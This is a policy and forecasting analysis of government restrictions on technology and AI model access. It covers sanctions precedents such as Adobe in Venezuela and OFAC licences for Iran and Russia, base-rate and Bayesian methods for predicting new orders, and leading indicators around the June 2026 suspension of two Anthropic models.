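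Losing access to services also affected people's safety. The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *U.S. Government, Companies Can Do More to Promote Internet Freedom in Iran* (2021) describes how Iranians without foreign services relied on domestic ones that the state could monitor and censor. Activists and dissidents, whom American policy was supposed to help, were especially exposed.

### Adobe in Venezuela

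Adobe went much further than the law required. On 5 August 2019 President Trump signed Executive Order 13884, which froze the Venezuelan government's property in the United States. In early October Adobe, which sells Photoshop and other design software by subscription, announced that it would close every account in Venezuela and gave customers until 28 October to download their work. The BBC's *Adobe shuts down Photoshop in Venezuela* reported that the company believed the order banned almost all business with the country, including refunds.

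The order targeted the Venezuelan government. OFAC (2023) explains that Americans may deal with Venezuela and its people as long as no blocked person is involved. Morrison Foerster's *Not Quite Cuba (Yet)* made a similar point in its title in August 2019, two months before Adobe acted. On 8 October The Next Web (2019) wrote that it was "hard to see" why the order's wording required such a drastic step.

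Adobe reversed its decision about three weeks after announcing it. Engadget (2019) reported on 29 October that the US government had given Adobe a licence to keep serving Venezuela, and that some customers had already said they were turning to pirated copies. Adobe promised to restore lost accounts within a week and added 90 days of free service.

Adobe's caution is understandable. The order covered anyone the government owned or controlled and anyone acting on its behalf, including the state oil company. Adobe could not easily tell whether a subscriber in Caracas was designing posters for a theatre or for a ministry. Closing every account probably cost it little because Venezuela's economy had collapsed, while serving a blocked customer could have led to a penalty. With the licence, Adobe no longer had to check every customer.

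Anthropic's shutdown for all users in June 2026 had a similar cause. Anthropic gave up its whole market for the two models, while Adobe gave up only one country. Companies seem to cut off too many people, even when it is expensive, if they cannot sort their customers quickly and the penalties are serious.

These cases cannot show how common such overreaction is, because companies that followed orders exactly would have attracted less attention. GitHub's remark about companies that blocked whole countries suggests overreaction was not rare.

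### Exceptions for ordinary communication

On 23 September 2022, during protests in Iran over the death of Mahsa Amini, OFAC issued General License D-2, which widened a 2014 version to cover more of the software and online services that ordinary Iranians use to communicate. In May 2024 OFAC added the licence to the permanent regulations. OFAC (2024) lists chat, social media, video calls, online games, e-learning and automated translation among the services that Americans may provide, whether free or paid. The licence mostly excludes Iran's government, and it also excludes business management software such as payroll programs.

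The licence also gave companies less reason to block too many people. A US cloud company with a foreign customer that runs a news site or a virtual private network (VPN, a tool for getting round censorship) for Iranians must check that customer, but need not investigate what each Iranian does with the service. GitHub (2022) said the change would "open the door for other platforms", which suggests some had stayed out of Iran because the earlier licence was too narrow or too unclear.

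OFAC made exceptions for Russia much faster. The president signed the order on services on 6 April 2022, and OFAC issued a general licence for telecommunications and internet communication the next day (Kelley Drye's *U.S. Issues Telecommunications & Internet Communications General License for Russia*). On 12 June 2024, OFAC both announced its first broad limits on IT and cloud services for Russia and renewed the licence (OFAC's *General License No. 25D*).

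The June 2024 limits took effect on 12 September, which gave companies three months to prepare. They ban Americans from supplying two groups of services to anyone located in Russia:

- IT consultancy and design, such as writing a custom program for a Russian company.
- Technical support and cloud access for software that companies use to manage their business or to design and manufacture products.

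OFAC (2024) gives examples of which online services the sanctions allow. A Russian factory cannot subscribe to an American cloud program for managing its supply chain, but a Russian company may subscribe to one for medical records. Russians can still use American internet services, VPNs and free web applications for email or documents. A Russian company's subsidiary in Cyprus may buy the supply-chain program if it does not share it with the parent in Russia. The BIS rule on remote computing for Chinese companies is stricter about foreign subsidiaries because it depends on where the customer is headquartered.

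OFAC's rules would allow some uses of a hosted AI model and prohibit others. A Russian student who uses a free chatbot to translate a letter is doing something close to what OFAC allows. An AI agent that writes a custom inventory program for a Russian company is doing work that fits OFAC's definition of IT design, which includes writing code to create an application. A developer that could not tell the student from the company would probably block both.

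| Restriction | When it began | When officials allowed access again | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's private and paid services, Iran | July 2019 | January 2021 | About 17 months |
| GitHub's private and paid services, Syria | July 2019 | September 2025 | Over 6 years |
| GitHub's private and paid services, Crimea | July 2019 | Not yet | Over 7 years so far |
| Adobe's accounts, Venezuela | Announced early October 2019 | By 29 October 2019 | About 3 weeks |
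| Services to Russia that the April 2022 order could cover | 6 April 2022 | 7 April 2022, for communication | 1 day |

OFAC's general licences for Iran and Russia kept chat and social media available because American officials wanted people in those countries to get round their governments' censorship. The same reasoning would apply to an ordinary chatbot, but much less to a model like Mythos 5, which officials restricted because they feared what foreigners could do with it. If the United States imposed sanctions on AI services, it would therefore probably exempt weaker models early and the strongest ones late or not at all.

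### How long sanctions last

Researchers have counted sanctions in several ways, with widely differing results. The largest collection is the Global Sanctions Data Base, whose fourth release covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. *The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025) defines a case broadly, so each separate official document, such as an executive order, can count as one, and so can sanctions known from press reports.

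A government that tightens existing sanctions with a new order may add a case to the database's count. The database records 25 new sets of sanctions on Russia in 2022, which brought the total to 38, and eight more in 2023. A forecaster could count these as 33 separate restrictions or as one policy that several governments widened 33 times in two years. Yalcin and colleagues warn that more cases do not mean a proportional increase in economic impact.

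They also conclude that governments seldom lift sanctions. The number in force grew by 31% in 2021, 25% in 2022 and 23% in 2023. Yet other studies find that most sanctions end.

| Study | Cases | Share ended by 2018 | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (2023) | 539 that began in 1994–2018 | 67% | 4.75 years |
| The same study, US acting alone | 152 | 57% | – |
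| GIGA (2019) | 292 | About 85% | US 8 years, EU 6 years |
| Attia and Grauvogel (2023) | 399 | Just over 73% | – |

The first study in the table used an earlier release of the database that Yalcin and colleagues describe, so the disagreement comes partly from timing. Many sanctions from the 1990s and 2000s had ended by 2018, before a wave of new ones began. Definitions also contribute to the disagreement. GIGA, the German Institute for Global and Area Studies, published the 2019 figures, and two of its researchers, Attia and Grauvogel, produced the 2023 figures from a larger set of cases. The share of sanctions that had ended by the same year was about 12 percentage points lower in the 2023 figures.

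The 539 sanctions had lasted an average of 4.75 years, but 177 of them had not ended, so their final length was unknown. The sample also leaves out sanctions that began before 1994, including the US embargo on Cuba, which is more than 60 years old. About 70% of the sanctions lasted less than six years, but a forecaster who relied on that figure would badly misjudge the few that last for decades.

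A single dispute distorts the American figures. In 2003 the Bush administration sanctioned more than 35 countries that would not promise to shield Americans from the International Criminal Court. President Obama lifted sanctions of this kind on 44 countries in 2009. About a quarter of the 150 US cases GIGA counts therefore come from one decision to impose sanctions and one to lift them. Treating these cases as independent would make six-year sanctions look much more typical than they are.

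End dates are also uncertain, because governments lifted sanctions gradually in more than 43% of GIGA's cases. Only 5% of US decisions to impose sanctions included an expiry date, and about 10% required a review. Attia and Grauvogel find that sanctions with clearly stated conditions for ending them tend to be shorter.

The biggest problem with applying these averages to online services is that they measure how long a sanction lasts, not how long customers go without the service. The Iran sanctions have been in force since 1995, but GitHub's restrictions there lasted about 17 months. The Venezuela order was still in force in January 2023, more than three years after Adobe got permission to serve the country. A forecast about AI should therefore give separate probabilities for a sanction ending and for a particular service returning while the sanction is still in force.

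## How often, and how fast, do controls spread from hardware to access?

The United States issued its first general rule on AI chips in October 2022. It extended controls to model weights 27 months later, in January 2025, and to hosted access 44 months after the chip rule, with the June 2026 order to Anthropic. Whether that is fast or slow depends on which past cases one compares it with, and so, largely, does how likely another order looks. Forecasters call the chosen set of cases a reference class, and the frequency of an event within it a base rate.

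### Five histories side by side

The table compares AI models with the chip controls, encryption, satellite imagery and sanctions on online services. The levels come from the six-level scale for AI, so they are rough equivalents for the other cases.

| History | First control | First limit on use or services | Highest level | Own citizens restricted? | First loosening | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
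| AI chips | October 2022 | November 2026, remote computing | 2 | No | About October 2024 | Company letters, then published rules |
| Encryption | Early Cold War | None at home | 5, for exports and online publication | Free to use it, but needed a licence to post code online | 1992, for 40-bit products | Arms-export list, then Commerce rules |
| Satellite imagery | October 1992 | October 2001, Afghanistan | 6, for the sharpest images | Yes | December 2000 | Operating licences, a purchase, requests |
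| Sanctions on Iran | 1995 | 1995 | 5 | Only as suppliers | By 2014, for communication tools | Emergency orders and regulations |
| AI models | January 2025, weights | June 2026, hosted access | 4 | Yes, for 18 days, as a side effect | May 2025 | Published rule, company letter, requests |

These dates involve judgement. Counting from the August 2022 letters to Nvidia and AMD would add six weeks to each AI lag. Congress limited satellite pictures of Israel in 1996, but no customer lost access to pictures they could otherwise have bought until the Pentagon's purchase in 2001.

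The time between the first control and the first limit on use varies widely. It was nine years for satellite imagery and zero for sanctions, which covered services from the start. The United States never limited domestic use of encryption in about 50 years of controls. In October 2022, a forecaster who had only these three histories might have taken the median and expected a limit on AI access in about 2031. The order to Anthropic came five years earlier than that, but the median of three such different values is a very weak estimate.

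AI controls also skipped steps, covering hosted models five months before rented chips. The age of the chip controls is therefore a poor predictor of when the next access control will come.

The domestic public lost access in two of the five histories, satellite imagery and AI models, because sellers could not block only foreigners. Encryption companies could, so Americans mostly kept the strong version. A seller's ability to separate domestic from foreign customers seems to matter more than how long the government has restricted the technology.

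### From a count to a probability

Forecasters often turn a short record into a probability with a hazard rate, the expected number of events per unit of time. The method needs two formulas:

- rate = events ÷ years observed
- probability of at least one event within t years = 1 − exp(−rate × t)

The second formula assumes that events arrive independently and at a steady rate. At a rate of 0.24 a year, the chance of an event on any one day is about 0.07%, and the chance of a day without one is 99.93%. Multiplying the chances for all 365 days together gives a 79% chance of a year without an event, so the chance of at least one is 21%. The function exp(−0.24) gives the same 79% in one step.

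Take the event to be a public, binding US order that restricts civilian access to a named AI model, which is level 4 on the scale. By 5 December 2026 there had been one. The probability of another within 12 months depends heavily on when the counting starts:

- **From the chip rule of 7 October 2022.** One order in 4.16 years is a rate of 0.24 a year, which gives 21%.
- **From the announcement of Mythos on 7 April 2026.** One order in 0.66 years is a rate of 1.51 a year, which gives 78%.

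A rate counted from 2022 includes years when an order was barely possible. ChatGPT did not exist when the chip rule came out, and officials had little reason to restrict a hosted model until one could hack as well as Mythos. Those years lower the rate but are a poor guide to 2027.

Counting from April 2026 has the opposite fault. Mythos led to the order, so a forecaster who starts there has chosen the window knowing that it contains an event, and choosing windows that way would make almost any kind of event look frequent.

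Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, deal with the extreme version of this problem, in which the window begins at the first recorded event. They leave that event out of the count, because a window chosen to start at an event is certain to contain one. Counted from the order itself, the record is 0.48 years long and contains no further orders. The plain formula then gives a 0% chance of another, which is absurd so soon after the first. Sevilla and Erdil's formula, explained below, gives 67%. They warn that it does badly when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

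### What a prior does

A prior is a forecaster's estimate of the rate before looking at the record. Combining it with the record keeps a single event from determining the whole estimate.

Laplace's rule, the oldest simple method, estimates the chance of success in the next trial as (S + 1) ÷ (T + 2) after S successes in T trials. The rule works for coin tosses, but time doesn't divide naturally into trials. Sevilla and Erdil give the example of a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. Treating the decade as one trial gives a 67% chance of another decade without one, while treating it as ten yearly trials gives 52%.

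They fix this with a prior that gives the same answer whether time is measured in days, months or years. After S events in T years, the chance of no event in the next t years is (1 + t/T) to the power −S. They also recommend adding one imaginary event, which changes the power to −(S + 1), so that the formula still works when no event has happened yet.

A forecaster with some relevant history can add imaginary years as well. A prior of one order in five years adds one order and five years to the real record. Counting from 2022, that makes two orders in 9.16 years, and the chance of another within 12 months is 1 − (1 + 1/9.16)^−2, or 19%. Counting from Mythos, there are two orders in 5.66 years, and the chance is 28%.

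| Method | Counting from October 2022 | Counting from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hazard rate | 21% | 78% |
| Sevilla and Erdil's prior | 19% | 60% |
| The same, with one imaginary event | 35% | 84% |
| Prior of one order in ten years | 13% | 16% |
| Prior of one order in five years | 19% | 28% |
| Prior of one order in two years | 26% | 47% |

Sevilla and Erdil's prior contains almost no information, so it only slightly narrows the gap between the two windows' estimates. The informative priors narrow it much more, but partly by replacing the evidence with the forecaster's opinion. With the ten-year prior, the start date hardly matters because the prior adds more imaginary years than there are observed ones.

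The histories can support any of the three informative priors. No satellite company has received a binding order in 34 years of licensing, which would favour a prior of at most one order every ten years. BIS sent letters stopping particular chip sales in August 2022 and April 2025, which is closer to one every two years. The Anthropic order used the same kind of letter, so the chip record deserves more weight than the satellite record. A base rate of 20% to 50% is defensible, and anyone who quotes a single figure to the nearest percentage point is making an unstated judgement about the prior.

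The choice of prior would matter less with more events, but the record for AI contains a single order. In Sevilla and Erdil's example of large earthquakes in Chile, their method and Laplace's rule differ by 14 percentage points with the last three earthquakes and by five with the last 14.

### Orders that nobody has reported

The public knows about the June letter because Anthropic announced it. Other developers may have received letters and said nothing. An official review can also narrow a release without a letter. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that OpenAI had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic shut down its models. Outsiders learned of the limits the day before the launch, from The Information's report on a memo Sam Altman sent to his staff.

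It is unclear whether a forecaster should count GPT-5.6 as an event, because reports differ on how voluntary the restriction was. Fortune (2026) counted it as the second time in a month that a leading laboratory's best model had been held back, but noted that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary. Tom's Hardware (2026) cited a source who said that Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval, which sounds less voluntary. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the limited preview began. The centre criticises the administration, but its dates come from OpenAI's announcement and from Axios.

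The answer changes the rate a great deal.

| What counts as an event | Events | Counting from October 2022 | Counting from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, binding US orders | 1 | 21% | 78% |
| The same, plus the GPT-5.6 request | 2 | 38% | 95% |
| The same, plus one order that stayed secret | 3 | 51% | 99% |

Secret orders matter to a company planning its own product launch, but not to a forecaster whose question will be settled by news reports. If half of all orders never become public, the true rate counting from 2022 would be twice the public one, and the chance of some order within a year would be 38%. The chance of a *publicly reported* order would still be 21%, because half of the new orders would also stay hidden.

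An order that removes a model already on sale cannot stay secret for long, because customers notice. Any missing cases probably involve unreleased models or lists of early users. The administration's unpublished review framework might show how many there are.

### Where the assumptions fail

A rate estimated from one event is very uncertain. The standard 95% confidence interval for a count of one runs from 0.025 to 5.6 events. Over 4.16 years, that is consistent with a 1% to 74% chance of another order in the next 12 months. Even this range assumes that the rest of the method is right.

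The chip controls have changed often enough to test whether the rate of change stays steady. The count starts with the letters of August 2022, and four more changes followed by the end of 2024, or about 1.7 a year. At that rate, a forecaster on 1 January 2025 would have expected about three more by early December 2026, but there were eight. If the rate had stayed at 1.7, the chance of eight or more would have been about 2%. Much of the excess came from politics, since one administration rushed out rules in its last week and the next undid some of them. A hazard rate estimated from past events doesn't account for such political shifts.

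Events also cause each other. The order to Anthropic and the request to OpenAI came two weeks apart, from the same officials, after the same jump in hacking ability. Counting them separately from April 2026 gives a 95% chance of another event, while counting them as one episode brings it back to 78%. One episode is probably closer to correct, because OpenAI might well have launched GPT-5.6 openly if Anthropic had not just lost two models.

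An order can make the next one less likely too. If developers now do what officials ask, the government has less need to issue another. Someone counting binding orders may then conclude that control has eased when it has only moved to level 3. Governments can also react to forecasts. Vermeer (2024), in the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, cites President Kennedy's prediction that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever had them, partly because governments took such warnings seriously and negotiated a treaty to limit the spread.

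The five histories are not independent either. One bureau runs a single policy covering both chips and AI models, using the same kind of letter for each. The National Security Agency pushed for the encryption controls and is now pushing for limits on AI. Sanctions are a legal instrument rather than a technology, so including them guarantees a case in which controls happened. The table's five rows therefore provide perhaps three separate pieces of evidence.

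### Technologies that governments left alone

The table covers only technologies that were controlled, because histories of controls leave out technologies that had none. Any share computed from it will therefore overestimate the share for technologies in general.

The Internet is the clearest counterexample. According to Vermeer, the US government paid for the early research, became an important first customer and handed the network to private companies in 1995. It kept some influence through physical equipment but chose not to control the rest directly. When it asked the engineers who set Internet standards to make lawful interception easier, they refused.

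Controls on genetic engineering developed differently. In the early 1970s, scientists voluntarily stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms because they feared creating dangerous microbes. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and agreed to resume the experiments under restrictions, which US guidelines then adopted. The rules applied to laboratories, and ordinary people lost nothing because they were not using the technology. A later norm against editing the genes of human embryos failed in 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the first babies born from edited embryos, for which he went to prison for three years.

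Computers are a closer comparison because the government also began by controlling hardware. The 1990s limits on computer exports did not spread to remote use for well over a decade, although BIS considered the question in 2009.

Adding these cases and nuclear technology to the table gives seven technologies, if AI chips and models count as one and sanctions are excluded. The home public lost access to three of them: nuclear materials, some satellite images and, briefly, two AI models. It kept access to encryption, computers, the Internet and the products of genetic engineering. Nobody has a complete list of the technologies that governments might have restricted, so the base rate depends on which ones are counted. Adding smartphones, search engines and other products that few officials ever thought of restricting could lower it from three in seven to three in 20.

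A forecaster asking in 2021 whether the government would ever restrict access to AI needed to consider technologies that were never controlled. By June 2026 the government had restricted access, so the better comparison for the chance of *another* order is with technologies that a government had already restricted once, which is roughly what the table contains. The uncontrolled technologies still matter for level 6, the standing exclusion of ordinary citizens, because no government has yet taken that step with a domestic frontier model.

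### Software, weapon or infrastructure?

Vermeer argues that the right comparison depends on how AI develops. If it poses a serious risk of broad harm, takes large resources to build and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor, nuclear governance is the nearest model. AI that poses little risk could be governed like the Internet, and AI that is dangerous and easy to obtain could be governed like genetic engineering. He advises caution about copying the encryption controls.

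Officials may try something similar despite that advice, because the encryption controls gave the NSA some time.

The weapons class is useful for forecasting level 1 but much less useful for forecasting access. Nuclear controls work mainly by guarding materials that are hard to make, a description that fits advanced chips but not finished models. No democracy lets its citizens own a nuclear weapon, which would justify the highest forecasts if the cases were alike, but civilians never had nuclear weapons to lose, and the public already uses AI.

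Encryption is a better guide to open-weight models because encryption software and model weights are both files that anyone can copy, and volunteers abroad can publish their own. The encryption record suggests that a rule against publishing weights could last several years, but that officials would find it much harder to stop Americans from using models they had already downloaded.

A hosted frontier model most resembles a commercial satellite. One company keeps the expensive asset, sells what it produces, and can cut off customers within hours. A few American firms lead the market, and the government both regulates them and buys from them. The satellite record contains many informal restrictions but no formal orders, and most restrictions of known length ended within months. AI, by contrast, has already had one formal order, to Anthropic.

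The satellite record therefore suggests frequent requests and few orders. The chip record, which involves the same officials and legal tools as the Anthropic order, suggests more orders. A forecaster could use the satellite record for level 3 and rely mainly on the chip record for level 4. Within the chip record, the relevant events are letters to named companies. Published chip rules were about twice as frequent, but they concern hardware, and treating each one as a sign of coming limits on users would have produced false alarms throughout 2023 and 2024.

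## What signs come before a new restriction?

A forecaster should start with a base rate of 20% to 50% for another binding order within a year and adjust it as news comes in. Leading indicators are observable signs that tend to come before a new control. Since 2022, they have often given months of warning before a published rule about chips, but very little before a letter to a single company.

### How a sign changes a forecast

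Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a new order within 12 months at 20%, then sees a sign that is four times as likely before an order as otherwise. Out of 100 such years, 20 would have an order and 80 would not. If the sign appears in 60% of the years with an order and 15% of the others, it appears in 12 years of each kind. Half of the 24 years with the sign have an order, so the forecast rises to 50%.

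You can get the same answer faster by using odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying by four makes them 4 to 4, or 50%. Statisticians call the multiplier a likelihood ratio and the method Bayes' rule. Not seeing the sign lowers the forecast from 20% to about 11%, because in the same example the sign is missing from 8 of the years with an order and 68 of the years without one.

The ratio compares how often a sign appears before an order with how often it appears at other times, so a sign that appears before every order can still be useless. Officials express concern about AI and hackers almost every month, whether or not an order is coming, and the ratio for such remarks is therefore close to one.

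If two independent signs were each four times as likely to appear before a restriction as otherwise, seeing both would raise the probability of a restriction from 20% to 80%. But signs are rarely independent. On 5 May 2026 the press described a White House plan to vet new models, and the next day a senior official discussed the idea on television. Both reflected the same White House debate, so together they deserve little more weight than either alone.

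### Ten things to watch

In the table, a sign is a false alarm if no matching restriction followed within 12 months. The samples are tiny and include only cases that became public.

| Sign | Where to look | Lead time before a control | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS letter to one company | Company filings and announcements, leaks | 42 days before the 2022 chip rule | 1 of 3, with one too recent to judge |
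| New control-list entry for AI software or models | Federal Register | No wider control followed | 2 of 2 |
| BIS withdraws its opinions on remote use | BIS website | Has not happened | – |
| House passes an export-control bill on remote access | Congress.gov | 10 months before the November 2026 rule | 1 of 2 |
| Licence conditions about remote users | Federal Register | 10 months before the same rule | 1 of 2 |
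| Nationality checks by AI companies | Terms of service, help pages | No known case | – |
| Staged release that cites a government request | Launch announcements | 38 days before the August 2026 framework | 0 of 1 |
| Demands for security clearances | Leaks, job advertisements | Too recent to judge | – |
| Publicised attack or scandal | News reports | Unclear | At least 1 of 2 |
| Official says controls are coming | Interviews, social media | 27 days before the June 2026 executive order | 1 of 2 |

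A BIS letter restricts its recipient and may be a sign of a wider restriction. So far only the 2022 letters to chip makers have led to a general rule. Other departments don't have to approve a letter, so fewer people can leak it in advance.

**Control-list entries.** BIS created its temporary 0Y521 category in 2012. An entry lasts one year unless BIS extends it or moves the item to a permanent entry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Amends Regulations Governing Export and Reexport of Geospatial Imaging Software* (2020). In January 2020 BIS used the category for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images and other geographic data. Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada. Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control* (2020) distinguishes this entry from the broader AI controls BIS was then studying. BIS renewed the entry for another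 year in January 2021, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Extends Temporary Export Controls on Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Software* (2021), but no general control on AI software followed.

The January 2025 entry for model weights, which the government never enforced, was also a poor guide. A temporary entry for hosted models, however, would itself be a level 5 control on every developer whose model met its terms.

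A new restriction could follow if BIS withdraws any of the three opinions that companies cite when they treat remote use as outside the export rules. The 2014 opinion matters most for AI. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), it holds that customers who use software in the cloud without downloading it do not receive an export. People use Fable 5 this way. BIS's *Advisory Opinions* page is the place to watch for a withdrawal.

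Withdrawing that opinion would unsettle every American company that sells online software abroad, so BIS would be unlikely to do it unless it was planning a new control. A withdrawal would therefore be strong evidence that a restriction is coming. But a forecaster who waited for one would have missed the June order, which Commerce issued while the opinion was still posted.

The House voted for the Remote Access Security Act twice. Neither vote produced a law, but BIS restricted the same activity by rule ten months after the second. A House vote may therefore predict what officials will do with their existing powers better than it predicts what Congress will enact. The Senate version mentions using remote access to train models that could help with weapons of mass destruction or offensive hacking, which indicates what worries its sponsors.

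Chuck Schumer, who will lead the Senate from January, called AI legislation a "medium term" priority, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic restricts Claude's cryptography work as concerns mount over AI's rapid development* (2026). Even after a law passed, it would take time to affect customers, because BIS would have to write the rules.

**Licence conditions.** Officials sometimes make a requirement a condition of a permit before imposing it on everyone. BIS did so with its advance approvals for data centres in 2024. In January 2026 it made Chinese buyers of the H200 chip promise "rigorous" customer checks to stop unauthorised remote use, according to the Federal Register. The general rule on remote computing came that November. The Federal Register had already published a warning in October 2023 that China could rent the equivalent of a supercomputer, according to the National Law Review.

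**Nationality checks** are better evidence of who would lose access than of whether an order is coming. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality in June, the order would have disrupted American customers less, and officials might have found it easier to issue. After the cutoff, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to identify which foreign employees could reach restricted models, including through internal tools that call a model automatically. Companies also check identity to prevent fraud or keep children out, so a forecaster should count only checks of citizenship or residence.

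**Staged releases.** The sign is a launch notice that mentions a government request, since developers also limit launches for their own reasons. When OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, it said it was working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases", as quoted by Mayer Brown. Officials finished their review framework by 3 August, but no binding order to OpenAI became public. The sign therefore correctly predicted level 3 but would have been a false alarm for level 4.

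**Security clearances.** The National Security Agency's proposal to require clearances for sensitive AI cryptography work became public only in December 2026, so it has no track record yet. The closest precedent, the agency's review of cryptography papers in the 1980s, never became compulsory. Job advertisements could be a public sign that clearance requirements are spreading. Companies with defence contracts already hire people with clearances, so the relevant advertisements are those that require one for mathematical research or for training models.

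**Attacks and scandals.** *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the November rule on remote computing as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive. The scandal may have affected the timing, but lawyers had long expected the rule. After the September 2001 attacks, a senator called for encryption controls, but the effort failed within weeks. Most hacking incidents pass without a new restriction, so counting only famous events makes this sign look more reliable than it is.

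**Officials' statements** seem to be a better guide to the subject of a control than to its strength or date. On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that the administration might require future models to be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug", according to Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order* (2026). An order followed 27 days later, but it was voluntary. In May 2025 the administration promised to replace the AI Diffusion Rule, and it took 18 months to do so.

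### What a forecaster could see by 11 June

The day before Commerce cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the public record contained signs in both directions.

| Date in 2026 | Sign | Days before the order | Did it suggest an order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | House passes the Remote Access Security Act | 151 | Weakly, because it was mainly about chips |
| 30 April | White House opposes wider access to Mythos | 43 | Yes |
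| 5 and 6 May | Reports of a vetting plan, then Hassett's remark | 38 and 37 | Yes |
| May | White House cancels the signing of an executive order | 12 or more | No |
| 31 May | BIS issues guidance on chips on a Sunday | 12 | Weakly |
| 2 June | President signs a voluntary order | 10 | No |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public | 3 | No |

The most useful sign was the White House's objection of 30 April. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported that officials were worried about security and the supply of computing power. The government was telling a specific company that too many people would have access to a specific model. The dispute seemed to ease a few weeks later, when officials approved a list of 111 organisations.

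Other signs pointed to a softer policy. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in early May that some officials wanted early access to new models without the power to block them. The White House then cancelled the signing of an order because President Trump feared it would slow American companies, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

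David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, wrote on 2 June that the executive order "expressly forbids" a new licensing system (quoted in NewsBusters, *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, 2026). Ten days later Anthropic needed a licence, because the order had left the Commerce Department's existing export powers intact. Forecasters should therefore check whether an official denial covers the other departments that could act.

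BIS gave mixed signals. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) calls the Sunday guidance "a rare weekend release", which suggests some urgency about China. Yet the agency had added nobody to its export blacklist since October 2025. S&P Global cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, as finding that this was the longest gap since 2008. A forecaster who judged BIS by its published lists would have thought it was doing little, but Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that major policies now came through private letters to individual companies.

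A numerical forecast would have been low. If orders come once in five years on average, the chance of one in any 30 days is 1.6%. If the signs in April and May together had a likelihood ratio of four, they would have raised the forecast to about 6%. Halving the odds after Sacks's post would have lowered it to about 3%. An order came the next day, but 3% was not an unreasonable forecast given the public evidence.

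The strongest sign was the National Security Agency's reported push for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, but it wasn't public. If such a push is 20 times more likely when an order is coming than when one isn't, knowing about it would have raised the 3% forecast to about 40%. Amazon's call to the Treasury on 11 June was also private. Even Anthropic, which had spent weeks testing its safeguards with the government, was surprised by the order.

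June is an easy test of this list, because anyone choosing indicators afterwards can pick ones that fit. Even so, most of the ten signs were absent, and two of those present, the House vote and the licence conditions, mainly concerned chips. The list fits the November rule better, since that rule followed both of those signs and the May guidance.

### What a forecaster could see before 30 June

The end of the order was easier to predict than its beginning. On the weekend after the cutoff, Sacks wrote that the problem "should be easily resolved". Talks stalled on 16 June, which suggested a long dispute, but two days later Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore the models and develop a joint way to judge how dangerous a jailbreak is. Anthropic's head of international business said the same day that he expected the models back "in the coming days". Full access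 returned 13 days later.

The Politico report was better evidence than the executive's confidence. Anthropic had called the order a "misunderstanding" on the first day, and it would probably have sounded hopeful whatever happened because it wanted to keep its customers. Politico reported specific terms, which would be harder to explain if officials weren't negotiating.

In his 26 June letter restoring Mythos 5 to approved organisations, Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress". Axios published the letter's main points by the next day, three days before he withdrew the controls. He also reserved the right to change his mind, but a cautious official would probably have done that whether or not he expected to withdraw the controls.

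The easing of restrictions may generally be more visible in advance than their tightening. Officials have a reason to keep quiet before ordering a restriction, since customers could rush to use or copy a model they were about to lose. During negotiations to ease one, the company wants to reassure customers and officials want credit for a solution. Nvidia likewise announced in July 2025 that officials had promised it H20 licences, a month before the administration settled the terms.

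### What can stand in for the secret signs

Most of the substitutes reveal a restriction soon after it starts, and a few give some warning of the next one.

Company filings are the most reliable sign because a listed company risks penalties if it misleads investors. Nvidia's filing made the 2022 chip letter public weeks before the general rule. Private AI developers do not have the same duty to disclose, but Herrera and Nolan reported in June that Anthropic had filed paperwork to list its shares. Once listed, Anthropic would find it hard to leave a letter that removed an important product out of its filings.

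Outages are a faster sign but a less reliable one, because services often fail for ordinary reasons. The pattern to look for is one company's newest models suddenly going down while its older ones keep working, as happened on 12 June.

Changes to terms of service can come earlier, though companies make them for many reasons. OpenAI cut off API access from China in July 2024, but no federal order on access to models followed within a year. Anthropic barred majority Chinese-owned companies in September 2025, nine months before the order. On 8 December 2026 Anthropic barred customers from using Claude to find new ways of breaking widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems that protect it. Eight days earlier, the press had reported the government's request for a pause in such research.

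How useful leaks are as a warning depends on how many people know about the restriction. Reuters had seen Lutnick's letter by Monday 15 June, three days after he sent it, according to the Miami Herald. OpenAI's memo to its staff about GPT-5.6 leaked before the launch. But the pause in code-breaking research, which affected no customers, stayed out of the press for at least a month.

### Signs in early December 2026

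Three current signs concern code-breaking: the proposed clearances, Anthropic's new terms and a speech on 8 December by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who said that breaking encryption should be "off limits to private parties". All three followed the same advances in AI mathematics, so a forecaster should count them as roughly one sign.

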